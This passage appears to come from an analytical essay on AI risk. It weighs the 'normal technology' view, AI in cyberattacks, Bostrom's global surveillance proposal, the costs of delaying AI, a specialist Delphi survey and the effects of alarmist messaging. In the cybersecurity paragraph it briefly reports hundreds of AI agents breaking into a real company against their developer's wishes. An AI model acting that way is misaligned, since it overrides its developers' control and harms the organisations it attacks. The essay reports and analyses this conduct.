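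Much of the recent evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Beginners with chatbots were no more likely to complete the laboratory tasks than those without them, and strategists doubted that AI advertisements had decided the midterm elections. According to their list of essays in *At a glance*, in August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor reported two case studies in which AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. After the year's break-ins, developers also paused training and admitted evaluators.

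Computer security fits it less well. Within a few months, AI went from completing about a third of the AI Security Institute's simulated attack to completing all of it, and hundreds of agents broke into a real company against their developer's wishes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is a tool people reliably control. Slow adoption can also make attacks worse, because a hospital needs a budget, a supplier and a maintenance window before it can install a patch, while a criminal can act without anyone's permission. A slow average speed of adoption is not reassuring if attackers adopt AI in a week and defenders adopt it as slowly as people adopted electricity.

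Narayanan (2026) defended the framework in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, before METR reported on the attack on Hugging Face. He called it correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. This is a concession, because he had earlier told O'Reilly that even self-improving AI would follow the usual pattern. He still maintains that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay one of the best pieces of writing about AI, but asks what happens if it is wrong on this point.

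### Who does most of the killing?

Lone attackers do a tiny share of deliberate killing, while armies, armed groups and ordinary murderers do most of it. Pinker suggests that Hitler, Stalin and Mao were responsible for most of the twentieth century's deaths from war and genocide. Each needed a state to do it. A government frightened of lone attackers might therefore build the tools that the next such leader would want.

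Bostrom's remedy, which he calls the High-tech Panopticon, shows how far this could go. Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. AI would analyse the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global output.

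Finding the right people would be much harder than paying for the cameras. If one person in a million wants to destroy civilisation, there are about 8,000 such people. A system that caught them all but wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000 would accuse eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept jailing 100 innocent people for each plotter. Even meeting that ratio would require a system that wrongly accused only one innocent person in 10,000.

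Bostrom names several of the dangers himself. Surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion and leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. A world government could adopt a bad ideology, with no other country left to show a better way. Stronger states might also fight worse wars, since the bloodiest wars depended on efficient taxation, conscription and propaganda. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers.

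Whether surveillance would save lives overall depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. Suppose it cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. That would save 9,000 lives a year on average. But if it also raised the yearly chance of a tyranny that kills 30 million by more than 3 in 10,000, it would cause more deaths on average than it prevented.

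The best reply to this objection is that the harm claim always covered governments and armed groups as well as individuals. They can be malicious actors too, and AI may help them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that power is spread out today partly because states and economies need people's work and consent. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, and clerks can refuse to draw up lists. If AI did both jobs, a dictator would need far fewer people to obey. The record of state violence is therefore a good reason to fear governments' use of AI, as well as a reason to distrust their promises of protection from it.

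Narrower controls avoid much of the danger. For example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. This would mean monitoring those companies instead of everyone in the world. Such a control would not stop someone from building a weapon out of batteries and glass, but nobody knows of a way to do that.

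### What would delay cost?

A pessimist who wants AI to arrive more slowly also has to count what people would lose by waiting. Tuberculosis alone kills more than a million people a year, although antibiotics can cure it, and better AI might speed up the search for shorter treatments and a more effective vaccine. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated "state risks", which grow with the time spent in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a particular change. Nuclear war and natural pandemics are state risks, and the arrival of very powerful AI is a step risk. Waiting may make AI's arrival safer, but it also leaves people exposed for longer to war, pandemics and diseases such as tuberculosis.

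Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.2 per cent chance each year of a catastrophe that kills a billion people, and that advanced AI would halve it. Delaying AI by ten years then adds about one percentage point to the risk, or ten million expected deaths. If AI medicine would also save a million lives a year, the delay leads to another ten million deaths, equivalent to a second percentage point. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of a similar catastrophe from AI itself by more than two points, for instance from 5 per cent to below 3. If that risk is only 1 per cent to begin with, a ten-year delay is not worthwhile.

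This objection is persuasive against delaying everything, but much weaker against delaying particular abilities. Refusing to help members of the public alter viruses prevents few cures, provided that qualified researchers can still get help. Delay is useful only if people use the time to patch software or build defences.

Pinker adds that worst-case thinking has itself caused harm, and he blames it for the Iraq War and much wasteful American military spending. He also points out that people predicted a nuclear terrorist attack by 1990, then by 2000, 2005 and 2010, and that anyone can keep making such a forecast by moving the date. But the failed forecasts do not show that the spending they encouraged was useless, because guarding nuclear material may have helped prevent an attack.

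### What specialists think

In a study published in June 2026, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers, and ran three rounds from September to November 2025. For each risk they knew about, the specialists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

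The table shows the average chance of catastrophe for the five risks they rated most severe. The second column assumes that governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective precautions.

| Risk | Without new precautions | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
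| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined figure. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 per cent, but the risks overlap heavily.

The specialists took both halves of the pessimistic argument seriously and shared the critics' worry about power. The sharp fall for competition does not show that they think cooperation is easy to repair, because the second column assumes that governments and companies make a reasonable effort, and the cooperation claim is about whether they will.

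"Catastrophe" also includes events much less severe than the word suggests. Losses of $100 billion count the same as a million deaths, and the researchers had already raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks seemed to cost more than that every year. Several years of ordinary fraud could therefore qualify as a catastrophe. In forecasting tournaments on events killing 800 million people, estimates of the chance by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

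The sample probably leans towards concern. Some participants nominated themselves, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 163 completed the survey. About 79 per cent of the sample came from Europe or North America. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, many of whom had chosen to spend their careers on it. Such specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued since 2024 that probabilities of existential catastrophe from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their argument seems right for the exact percentages here. The ranking is somewhat more useful, although the top four risks are almost tied.

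The study also did not cover what precautions would cost or which ones would work, so it lacks the comparison needed to judge whether delay is worthwhile.

### Does expecting the worst make it more likely?

Publishing such numbers could change what people do. In threshold games, people contribute when they expect others to, so a widely believed warning that everyone will cheat could lead more people to cheat.

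Experiments support part of this worry. In 2004 Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross reported that about two thirds of people cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when the researchers called it the Community Game, but only about one third when they called it the Wall Street Game. Tore Ellingsen and colleagues found a similar effect in 2012, but it disappeared when players moved one after the other. This suggests that the name changed what players expected of their partners rather than their own willingness to cooperate. If so, pessimistic language should do the most damage where nobody can see what the others are doing, and less where inspectors can report that a rival has kept its word.

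Fear does not generally paralyse people. In a 2015 meta-analysis of 127 papers, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages usually had a modest effect in the intended direction. The messages worked better when they included advice on what people could do, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they backfired. But much of this research concerned health, where a person can see a doctor without waiting for anyone else to act.

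Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested eleven ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Material meant to provoke negative emotions did the most to make people share information about climate change. None of the eleven got people to put more effort into a dull task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. Alarm about a shared risk may therefore be much better at spreading a message than at getting people to make sacrifices. But these were single, brief exercises, so they can't show how years of alarming news affect a population.

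Alarm can also produce the wrong action. Bostrom describes how Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, and how the American government responded by building one as fast as it could. Many of the scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. A warning about a rival gives people a reason to race, whether or not the rival is close to building the weapon. By contrast, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. That alarm concerned a few replaceable chemicals and involved no rival.
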